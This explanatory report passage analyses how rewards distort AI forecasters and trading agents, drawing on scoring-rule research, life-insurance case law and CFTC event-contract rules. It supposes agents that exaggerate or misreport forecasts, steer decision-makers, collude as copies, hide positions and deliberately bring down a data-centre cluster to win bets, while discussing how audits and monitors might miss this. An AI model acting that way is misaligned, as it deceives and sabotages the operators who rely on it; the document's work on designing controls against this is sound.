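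Oesterheld and colleagues show that several kinds of repeated training lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. This is a good reason to prefer such training to rewarding each published forecast for its own result. But the fixed point that training reaches can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that began at 65% would drift up to 90%, and one that began at 55% would drift down to 10%. In the hospital example, training never settles because there is no fixed point.

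### Penalties for misreporting

Chan adds an audit that may catch and penalize a forecaster that misreports. The audit is more likely to catch larger misreports. Chan also defines the honest report differently, as the probability before anyone hears the forecast. In the outage example that would be 0.3, which is the risk if the engineers do nothing but overstates the risk after they react.

In one of his models, the true probability moves towards the forecast, much as a forecast of inflation can lead people to buy early and push prices up. Suppose the original probability is 0.2 and it moves halfway to whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster receives a Brier score and loses one point if an audit detects a misreport, which happens with probability equal to the square of the report's distance from 0.2. The best report is then 0.05. A penalty of five points raises it to 0.17. No finite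 penalty makes it exactly 0.2, because as the misreport gets smaller, the expected penalty shrinks faster than the gain from steering the outcome.

Chan solves this by replacing the score with a flat fee. The forecaster then has no stake in the outcome, and only the expected penalty from an audit depends on its report, so it does best by being honest. Chan doubts that this carries over to AI systems, because it is unclear how to impose the penalty on them. In training, a developer could deduct points. The audit itself is harder, since an auditor who already knew that the honest answer was 0.2 wouldn't need the forecaster. Grading the agent's research, as Chai and colleagues did, is one way to look for dishonesty without knowing the answer.

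### When a stake in safety makes the warning less honest

If the operator also pays the adviser k when no outage occurs, the adviser has another reason to alarm the engineers with a high forecast. In the outage example, the adviser's best report becomes (0.85 + 0.25k)/3, up to a maximum of 1.

| Reward | Best report | True risk | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.283 | 0.229 | 0.054 |
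| Brier score plus a payment of 1 | 0.367 | 0.208 | 0.158 |
| A tenth of the Brier score plus a payment of 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A payment of 1 makes outages rarer but roughly triples the exaggeration. The arrangement in the last row suits an agent that controls the cluster, but it works very badly for an adviser whose only power is its report. Every week, the adviser reports that an outage is certain, whatever the evidence.

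An operator might still accept some exaggeration. If an outage costs $1 million, adding the payment of 1 to the Brier score lowers the expected loss from outages by about $21,000 a week, so the operator saves money only if the engineers' extra precautions cost less than that. But an operator that wants more precautions can keep the honest forecast and tell its engineers to take them at a lower level of risk.

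The engineers may also stop believing the adviser. Over 100 similar weeks, reports of 0.367 would lead them to expect about 37 outages, but they would see about 21. Without the payment, they would expect 28 and see 23, a difference that could easily be chance. If the engineers start to discount the warnings, the operator loses much of the safety gained from the exaggeration.

Accepting the distortion makes more sense when the principal can't change how people react and the harm is severe. In the hospital example, the Brier score gives the highest reward for a forecast of exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care. Adding a reward above 0.4 for each survivor makes a forecast just over 70% the better choice. That forecast is wrong by about 50 points, but 80 of every 100 such patients survive instead of 10. In the bank run example, a smaller reward is enough. With 0.05 for a period without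 a run, the newspaper's AI maximizes its reward by forecasting about a 3% chance of a run, and the true chance is then about 8%. Most depositors would prefer that to a forecast that makes a run almost certain.

### Asking about each possible response

The hospital would do even better to ask for two forecasts, one of the patient's risk with extra care and one of the risk without it. The correct answers are 20% and 90% whatever the doctors decide, so making the forecasts doesn't affect whether they are correct. An operator could likewise ask for the risk of an outage with and without maintenance.

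Boeken and colleagues show that this approach requires the forecast to influence the outcome only through the responses named in the question. If engineers who see a high number also move jobs to another cluster, the forecast for maintenance still depends on what the adviser said. The operator would then have to ask separately about maintenance with and without moving the jobs.

But only the forecast for the chosen response is tested. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when a principal always picks the option with the highest reported chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) gives an expert the right incentives. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from that paper to the Brier score. One option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest expert gets the first option chosen and expects a score of 0.75. If the expert instead gives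 the first option a 20% chance, the principal picks the second, the false forecast is never tested, and the expert's expected score rises to about 0.81.

The principal can remove this temptation by sometimes choosing at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme by Yiling Chen and others that gives every option some chance of selection and divides the expert's score by that chance. If the principal picks an option 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for that option by 100. The expert then does best by being honest about every option. But the operator would occasionally have to skip maintenance on a cluster it expected to fail, which may be acceptable for a test cluster but not for one that handles a hospital's records.

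### Paying for the recommendation

The principal doesn't need to choose at random if it follows the expert's recommendation and sells the expert shares in the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest. Suppose a share pays one point if there is no outage, and its price rises steadily from zero to one point as the expert buys up to one full share. An expert that expects a 95% chance of no outage with maintenance buys until the price reaches 0.95, so the amount it buys reveals its forecast. Its expected profit is 0.95²/2, or about 0.45. If the chance without maintenance is 80%, recommending no maintenance would earn it only 0.32.

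The adviser still has a stake in safety, but it no longer gains by exaggerating. It persuades the engineers with its recommendation and informs them with its purchase, whereas the earlier example used a single number for both. The method works only if the engineers follow the recommendation instead of reacting to the number. The operator also has to include the cost of maintenance in the value of the shares, or the adviser will recommend every precaution that helps at all.

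An operator that rewards good results can also add a small score for accuracy on the chosen option, and Boeken and colleagues specify how small it has to be. If the operator knows that any two options differ in value by more than 0.1, the accuracy score can vary by up to 0.1 points without giving the agent a reason to choose a worse option. Operators often won't know the smallest difference between their options, and if two options are nearly equal in value, the accuracy score can hardly vary at all.

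### Setting two forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, two forecasters compete, which suits advisers better than agents that can act. Each forecaster gives a probability for every option and is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's, so neither gains if the principal picks a more predictable option. When they disagree about an option, the principal believes the more favourable forecast.

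In the hospital, a single forecaster scored on accuracy might claim that patients are more likely to die with extra care than without it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the forecaster would get a high score for correctly predicting a 90% risk of death without it. A second forecaster can expose the lie. If the first predicts a 95% risk with extra care and the second predicts 20%, the hospital believes the second and gives the care. The second then beats the first by about 0.56 on average under the Brier score.

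The proof covers forecasters that know the same things. In equilibrium, the principal picks its best option and both forecasters are honest about that option, though they may be inaccurate about the others. Among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of competition can guarantee this. It also works with many options, because the principal can split them into two groups, ask which group contains the better choice, and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

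The two forecasters need equal information because an uninformed rival can't cancel the incentive to steer outcomes. A forecaster that gives every outcome a 50% chance always has a Brier score of 0.75. Its opponent then receives the ordinary Brier score minus 0.75, so the opponent again gains from predictable outcomes. Using two copies of one model is an obvious way to equalise what the forecasters know.

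The forecasters must also not collude. They can't both gain from the competition itself, since their scores add up to zero. But if both are also paid for every quiet week, they can both gain by giving the same exaggerated warning. Neither loses to the other, because both are wrong by the same amount. An operator that uses this method should therefore leave out the payment for quiet weeks.

The experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* used a simulated principal with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer the principal towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the actions it chose but less accurate across all eight actions, and the principal's benefit soon stopped growing. With competitive training, both accuracy and benefit kept improving. The same training also removed steering that a model had already learned.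 It worked fastest when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model, which suggests that the method can still work when the forecasters' information differs slightly. But the training deliberately let the models learn from their effect on the principal's choice, and nobody seems to have tried the method on real decisions.

### Taking predictability out of the score

An operator with only one forecaster can try to remove the reward for predictability directly. Steering pays because it reduces q(1 − q), the part of the expected Brier penalty that depends only on the event's true probability q. Boeken and colleagues estimate that part from repeated outcomes and take it out. For n outcomes that follow the same report, the penalty becomes

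penalty = (s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

where s is the share of outcomes in which the event occurred. On average this equals the squared gap between the report and the true probability. In the outage example, the adviser would therefore do best to report exactly 0.24.

The formula needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, but one cluster in one week provides only one. An operator with 20 similar clusters could get enough outcomes by giving all their engineers the same forecast, provided the engineers react alike and one outage doesn't cause another. The adviser would also have no preference between fixed points, such as the 10% and 90% chances of a run in the bank-run example.

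This score is unsafe for an agent that can restart machines. If the agent has reported 0.2 and only two of the 20 clusters have failed by Saturday, its penalty is about 0.005. If it brought down two more, the share of failed clusters would match its report, and the penalty would turn into a reward of about 0.008.

### An adviser with an interest in the decision

Sometimes a forecaster cares what the decision-maker does, whether or not the forecast event occurs. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high. If it is, the mayor will rent a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster, and the forecaster may get a kickback.

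Boutilier would give the forecaster a proper score and subtract whatever it gains from the mayor's decision. If the kickback is worth 0.2 points, the mayor deducts 0.2 whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. It doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as it can check afterwards what she decided.

The method assumes that the decision doesn't change the probability of the event, which is true of rain but not of an outage that maintenance could prevent. It could still help, for example, when an agent that forecasts demand for computing also gets a bonus for saving electricity. The agent could forecast low demand so that engineers switch machines off. If customers' demand doesn't depend on how many machines are running, the operator can cancel that incentive by deducting whatever bonus the engineers' decision earns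 the agent.

The deduction has to match the agent's gain. Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a margin, and always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, the expert can gain no more than that margin by lying. Under the Brier score, a margin of 0.01 still allows a misreport of up to 10 percentage points, since 0.1² is 0.01. The harm is limited because the incentive to misreport is strongest near the principal's threshold, where the two decisions are almost equally good. A developer can read the size of an electricity bonus from the reward formula, but may not know what other goals the agent has learned.

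## Enforcing a stake rule on AI forecasters and trading agents

A developer who wrote an agent's reward formula can read the agent's stake from it. An exchange or regulator has to infer the stake from accounts and documents, which the people who profit may have arranged to look harmless. Life insurers faced this problem in the 2000s, when investors found ways to profit from strangers' deaths while technically satisfying the insurable-interest rule.

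### Policies taken out for strangers

People in the United States have been free to sell their life insurance policies since *Grigsby*, and an active resale market has developed. Around 2004, financial firms began to pool these policies and sell shares in the pools. Investors soon wanted more policies than elderly people had to sell, so promoters arranged new ones. In this practice, called stranger-originated life insurance, someone takes out a policy on their own life so that an investor with no insurable interest can own it.

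Many of these deals used a trust, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. In December 2006 Price Dawe set up a trust, which obtained a $9 million policy on his life the following March. According to the insurer, an investment firm bought the right to the trust's money about two months later for $376,111. The trust still owned the policy, so nobody had to change the name on it. Parliament had tried to prevent this kind of concealment in 1774 by requiring policies to name whoever would benefit, but a trust's name doesn't show who will get the money.

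Dawe died in 2010. The insurer received two rival claims, investigated, and went to court more than three years after issuing the policy. By then the policy's terms barred most challenges, because insurers promise not to contest a life policy once it has run for two years. In *PHL Variable Insurance Company v. Price Dawe 2006 Insurance Trust* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a policy without an insurable interest never comes into force, so its two-year limit on challenges never takes effect.

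The court still allowed people to insure their own lives intending to sell the policy immediately, provided they weren't acting as cover for someone else's bet. It judged this by looking at who paid the premiums. If an investor provides the money and the insured person has agreed to hand over the policy, the investor has in effect bought insurance on a stranger, regardless of how the documents are worded.

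New York's highest court had been more permissive a year earlier, in *Kramer v Phoenix Life Ins. Co* (2010). Arthur Kramer had obtained $56.2 million of life insurance in 2005 through two trusts for his adult children, who passed their rights to investors. Allegedly, neither he nor the children paid any premiums. The court ruled that state law let a person buy a policy on his own life and immediately transfer it to a stranger, even if that was his only purpose. He had to decide knowingly and voluntarily and initiate the purchase himself, but the majority held that he could meet these conditions even if he had an arrangement with an investor, as long as nobody coerced him.

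The court split 5–2 and applied the law as it stood before the state amended it in 2009, JD Supra reported. The amended law bans stranger-originated life insurance outright. Rivkin Radler's *Stranger-Originated Life Insurance and Life Settlements After 'Kramer'* (2011) cites the ban as a likely reason the ruling didn't lead to an unregulated market.

### Who had a reason to object

While the insured person was alive, almost everyone who understood the arrangement gained from it. The insured got cash, the promoter got a fee, and the investor got a chance of a large payout. The insurer collected premiums and might not have known anything was wrong.

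Kramer's death changed the parties' incentives. His widow refused to give the investors copies of the death certificate and claimed the insurance money for his estate. Two insurers asked the court to rule that they didn't have to pay anyone. One investor said it had bought its policy in good faith and should be paid.

Insurers had a reason to object sooner. Judge Smith, who dissented in *Kramer*, pointed out that an investor who knows more than the insurer about someone's health can win money from the insurer without harming anybody. The insurers' trade association condemned the majority's decision, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *ACLI Blasts New York Court Decision Allowing STOLI Transactions* (2010). But Loshin warned that an insurer with doubts about a policy may do better to collect premiums for years and object only when it receives a claim. Delaware's ruling makes waiting safer because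 the insurer's right to object doesn't expire after two years.

The insurer gains less by waiting if it has to return the premiums with interest. The law firm Carlton Fields describes a 2023 Delaware case, *Wilmington Trust v. Sun Life*, in which the parties disputed the premiums on a void policy and the interest on them.

Delaware also lets the dead person's estate recover the payout from an investor who had no right to it. Beverly Berland bought a $5 million policy in 2006 using a loan secured only by the policy, after signing a form that falsely said she had $10 million in assets. In 2008 she sold the policy for $453,822.88, repaid the loan and kept $73,594.05. She died more than seven years later, and the insurer paid an investor, Lavastone, about $5.04 million.

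Her estate sued for the money. In *Lavastone Capital LLC v. Estate of Beverly E. Berland* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an estate can recover the payout on an illegal policy even if the insured person took part in the fraud and profited from the sale. The investor can keep the money only if it shows that it was a victim of the fraud. The court also said borrowing to pay the premiums doesn't by itself make a policy illegal, as long as the insured person actually pays them and has a lawful purpose.

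This remedy is hard to defend as fair, because it could give millions of dollars to the family of someone who lied to an insurer. It makes more sense as enforcement, because it gives a person outside the deal a strong reason to expose it. Investors who expect to lose the payout should also be more careful about what they buy. After the *Price Dawe* ruling, Radey Law (2011) predicted that investors would pay less for policies because a court might void them. People selling genuine policies would bear part of that cost.

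An AI agent's hidden stake is likely to attract even fewer objections. The developer benefits from a good forecasting record and the owner from trading profits, while the people who rely on the data centre may not know that the agent has a stake.

### American rules for event contracts

Congress lets the CFTC ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule banned all five kinds without defining them, and the law firm Cahill says nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, June 2026) proposed a replacement. The agency approved the final version on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

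The final rule is not yet in force and takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The CFTC will first decide whether a contract involves one of the listed activities. If it does, the agency will weigh benefits such as hedging against dangers such as manipulation, in a review lasting up to 90 days. It will treat a bet on a single action in a game as easier to manipulate than a bet on a broad sporting result.

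The rule screens contracts by subject before manipulability, whereas Macey and Enriques start with whether a trader can influence the event. A contract on a cyberattack would probably qualify for review as unlawful activity. A contract on an ordinary data-centre outage might not, even though the agent running the cluster could decide the result. The exchange would still have a separate duty not to list easily manipulated contracts, so a lot depends on how carefully it checks them. Exchanges have many contracts to check. Macey and Enriques report that they listed about 220 in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

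In September 2026, CFTC staff gave the exchanges more specific advice on contracts about whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). Exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing them. The advice still allows contracts that Macey and Enriques would presume too easy to rig. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) criticises the agency more broadly for misapplying the law and burdening itself with procedure.

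Exchanges also ban insiders. Kalshi's rules bar people from trading on an event if they have confidential information about it or can influence the result. But to block a trade in advance, the exchange has to recognise the trader as an insider. George Santos traded there on his own attendance at a speech, even though his connection to the event was obvious. A congressman's aide or a baseball player's cousin would be much harder to identify.

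The first American criminal case over insider trading in event contracts came in April 2026, when prosecutors accused a master sergeant in the Army of placing bets based on secret details of a covert operation. In May, the same office charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million by trading on the company's unreleased search rankings. Macey and Enriques still described both cases as allegations in August. Both concern the misuse of secrets, so neither establishes how courts would treat a trader who caused the event they bet on.

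A data rule that the CFTC approved on 23 November may do more to reveal who has a stake. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reprints the announcement. According to Gayed's investment newsletter, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (2026), exchanges will have to file each trader's name, address, occupation and employer every day. They must also identify anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. The rule also requires exchanges to report how each contract settled and which source they used.

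The first requirements start on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The identity files come about a year after publication, so regulators won't have them until late 2027.

None of these measures is reported to include rules for AI agents that trade. The listing rules apply to a contract regardless of who trades it, and the identity files cover the people and companies behind an account. Gayed lists no entry for whether software chose the trades, which model it used or what equipment it could control. If a company's agent caused an outage to win a bet, the file might identify the company but not show that its agent could restart the cluster.

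### What an enforcer needs to know about an agent

An enforcer needs five facts about an agent to apply a stake rule. How many it can check depends on where the agent works. Most are very hard to establish in a pseudonymous market, such as one that records trades on a blockchain without requiring names.

| Fact to establish | Inside one organisation | On a regulated exchange | On a pseudonymous market |
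|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Reward code and company accounts | Account holder, guarantor and large backers | The receiving account, but not its owner |
| What else the principal holds | All its accounts and contracts | Its positions on that exchange | Positions in that account |
| Whether accounts or copies act together | Which copies are running, their messages and their rewards | Accounts with a common owner or backer | Shared funding or similar timing |
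| Whether it can profit through another asset | Everything the agent may trade | Related contracts on that exchange | Related assets in the same account |
| Whether a claimed interest is real | Whether a loss lowers the agent's reward | Documents the exchange asks for | Almost nothing |

Backers can avoid the 10% threshold by splitting an account's profits. If twelve backers share the profits equally, each has about 8.3%, and none has to appear in the file as a large backer. An AI agent adds a problem that a human trader doesn't, because the agent and the account's owner can have opposite stakes. An agent rewarded only for trading profit gains from an outage if it holds "yes" contracts on one, even if its company would lose far more. An exchange could verify the company's loss perfectly and still approve a dangerous arrangement, because no file it receives includes the agent's reward.

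**Other positions.** An exchange can miss cover that a trader holds elsewhere, as either insurer could have done in *Hebden v West*. Suppose an outage would cost a company $1,000, and it holds "yes" contracts that would pay $800 on each of two exchanges. Each holding looks like a partial hedge, but together they would leave the company $600 better off after an outage. Once the CFTC has identity and position reports from both exchanges, it could in principle add up the company's positions. It would still miss contracts on an overseas market or a private bet with a bank.

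A company could run fifty copies of an agent through fifty subsidiaries, each holding $2,000 of outage contracts, and reward every copy on the combined profit. A copy with access to the cluster would then have an effective stake of $100,000, although its own account holds only $2,000. On a regulated exchange, the parent company should appear as a large backer of every account. On a pseudonymous market, an investigator can look for accounts that received money from the same source or traded within seconds of each other, but an agent can easily avoid both patterns.

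Copies of one model that work for unrelated customers are harder to classify. They may make the same trades at the same moment without communicating, because they had the same training. Similar trading therefore doesn't prove collusion, but the copies could still share a fault. To measure this risk, an exchange would need the developer to report which customers use the model.

An agent may have a stake in an outage without holding any outage contracts. Suppose it has shorted $500,000 of a cloud company's shares, which means it has borrowed and sold them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If an outage cuts the share price by 2%, the agent makes $10,000, as much as it would collect on 10,000 one-dollar "yes" contracts. The exchange that lists the outage contracts would still record the agent's stake as zero.

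Past prices can help find such positions. Europe's rule on government debt lets investors use correlation to show that a swap is a genuine hedge, and an enforcer could use the same method to look for disguised bets. The method works poorly for rare events. If the cloud company has had one serious outage in five years, its share price over the past year may not show how far it would fall after another.

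**Whether a claimed interest is real.** The Delaware court's attention to who paid the premiums suggests testing a claimed hedge by finding out who would bear the loss. Suppose a customer says an outage would cost it $1 million and asks to hold $800,000 of "yes" contracts. If an insurance policy already covers $900,000 of the loss, the customer's exposure is only $100,000, and with the contracts an outage would leave it $700,000 better off. An exchange that asked only for proof of the $1 million loss would miss this, so it should ask for the insurance policy too.

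A developer can give an auditor equally misleading evidence about an agent, perhaps unintentionally, such as a reward formula with a large penalty for outages. If training compares attempts that share one cluster, as in the earlier GRPO example, every attempt gets the same penalty and the model learns nothing from it. The auditor therefore has to check how training used the formula. A trial on a test cluster would be better, because the auditor could change the agent's stake and see whether the agent restarts machines more often.

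### Four controls on one agent

An operator can refuse the question, separate forecasting from acting, limit the agent's net exposure, or audit what happened after settlement. The choice depends largely on what the operator can observe.

| Control | What the enforcer has to observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the question | Whether the agent can influence the event | Another question that depends on the same event |
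| Separate forecasting from acting | Messages and rewards that connect the agents | A hidden channel or a joint reward |
| Limit net exposure | Every reward and position that depends on the event | A single undisclosed position |
| Audit after settlement | Why the event happened | Interference that looks like routine work |

Suppose the data-centre agent forecasts outages for a Brier score and also buys outage contracts for its operator. It gets one point for every $1 million the contracts pay, and it holds contracts that pay $0.3 million if the cluster goes down. After a forecast of 0.8, it gets 0.60 more points from its score and 0.30 more from its contracts if the cluster goes down than if it stays up, so its stake is 0.90.

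**Refusing the question** requires the least information. The operator sees from the agent's permissions that the agent can restart the cluster, so it stops asking the agent for outage forecasts and forbids it to hold outage contracts. This removes the stake of 0.90 without anyone having to calculate it. But if the operator still pays the agent for predicting whether the cluster will meet its monthly uptime target, the agent may still gain from an outage. The operator therefore has to refuse every question that an outage could settle, and it loses the agent's forecasts on those questions.

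**Separating forecasting from acting** lets the operator still get a forecast. The operator gives the outage question to a second agent that can read the logs but can't send commands, and moves the trading to a third agent that has no access to the cluster. The agent that runs the machines receives no forecasting score or trading profit. It can still send the forecaster its maintenance schedule, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess when restarts are due.

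The operator then has to monitor what the forecaster sends. A forecaster that can write free text might predict an outage on Monday and then recommend a restart on Saturday night. Letting it send only a probability prevents such recommendations, although engineers may still react to the number. The operator must also check how the agents are rewarded. If the developer trains all three on the team's total score, the agent running the cluster again has a stake of 0.90, even though every permission is set correctly.

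A company can easily inspect separation within its own systems because it controls the permissions and the training. An exchange can't inspect this itself, so if the company promises that its trading agent has no access to the cluster, the exchange would have to trust the company or require an outside auditor to confirm it.

**Limiting net exposure** lets one agent do all three jobs. The operator pays the agent if the event does not happen, and makes that payment large enough to cancel what the agent would otherwise gain from the event happening. If the agent holds $0.3 million of contracts, the payment has to be $1.3 million, because the forecasting score can add a stake of up to $1 million.

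| Source of the agent's stake in an outage | After a report of 0.8 | After a report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting score | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Outage contracts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Non-occurrence payment | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Total the operator knows about | −0.40 | 0 |
| Contracts on a customer's service, in another account | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Actual total | 0 | 0.40 |

Another department has given the agent an account with $0.4 million of contracts that pay if a customer's website fails, and the website runs on this cluster. The operator has not counted this account and believes the agent can never gain from an outage. With the contracts included, an agent that reports 1 gains 0.40 by bringing the cluster down. Omitting one account is enough to reverse the agent's incentive, so an exposure limit is only as reliable as the list of positions it is based on. The operator can allow for missing positions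 by making the payment larger, but this also gives the agent a stronger motive to hide outages.

**Auditing after settlement** requires the auditor to find out why the cluster failed, but it doesn't require a complete list of positions. Engineers would need a log of every command, kept where the agent couldn't edit it, and would have to judge whether a restart at 23:00 on Saturday was sensible maintenance. The agent might have an ordinary explanation ready. Investigators on an exchange have even less evidence. Macey and Enriques argue that trading data can reveal a suspicious advantage but can't by itself establish that a trader broke a duty to get it.

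Taking back the reward isn't enough to deter interference if some of it escapes detection. If auditors catch half of all deliberate outages, they have to cancel the 0.90 the agent gained and deduct more than another 0.90 in each case they catch.

Audits also have to finish in time. *FutureWorld* updates its model the evening after each forecast, so a similar training program would have reinforced the restart well before a week-long audit ended. An operator that relies on audits should withhold the reward, and any training on it, until the auditors have reported.

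On an exchange, the traders who lost money could help with enforcement, as Berland's estate did. If the ordinary traders in the five-minute Bitcoin contract could recover their losses from whoever rigged the result, some would have good reason to pay for an investigation. Many traders who had lost fairly would also complain, so the exchange would need a neutral person to decide the claims and perhaps a fee to discourage weak ones. On a pseudonymous market, the losers would have nobody to sue, so this would work only if the market held back the winnings.

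### Choosing among the controls

For an agent inside one organisation, separation is the best first choice. It preserves the forecast, and the operator can verify the separation by reading a list of permissions and the training settings. A net exposure limit is more fragile but still necessary for an agent that has to run the cluster and earns rewards that an outage could affect. Audits are a good backup for both, because they may uncover a channel or an account that the operator overlooked.

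A regulated exchange can refuse a contract or ask for documents before it allows a large position. It can't see an agent's reward, so it shouldn't accept the principal's insurable interest as proof that the agent is safe. The identity files would be more useful if they also named the model behind an automated account and described any control it had over the event. A principal could lie about this, as Berland did about her assets, but investigators would then have a specific claim to check.

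The operator of a pseudonymous market can decline to list a contract, but it can't reliably exclude one trader or measure anyone's total exposure. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to enforce the rule. A company that doesn't want its agent to bet on outages can withhold the money and passwords the agent would need to trade, and block its access to the market from the company's network.
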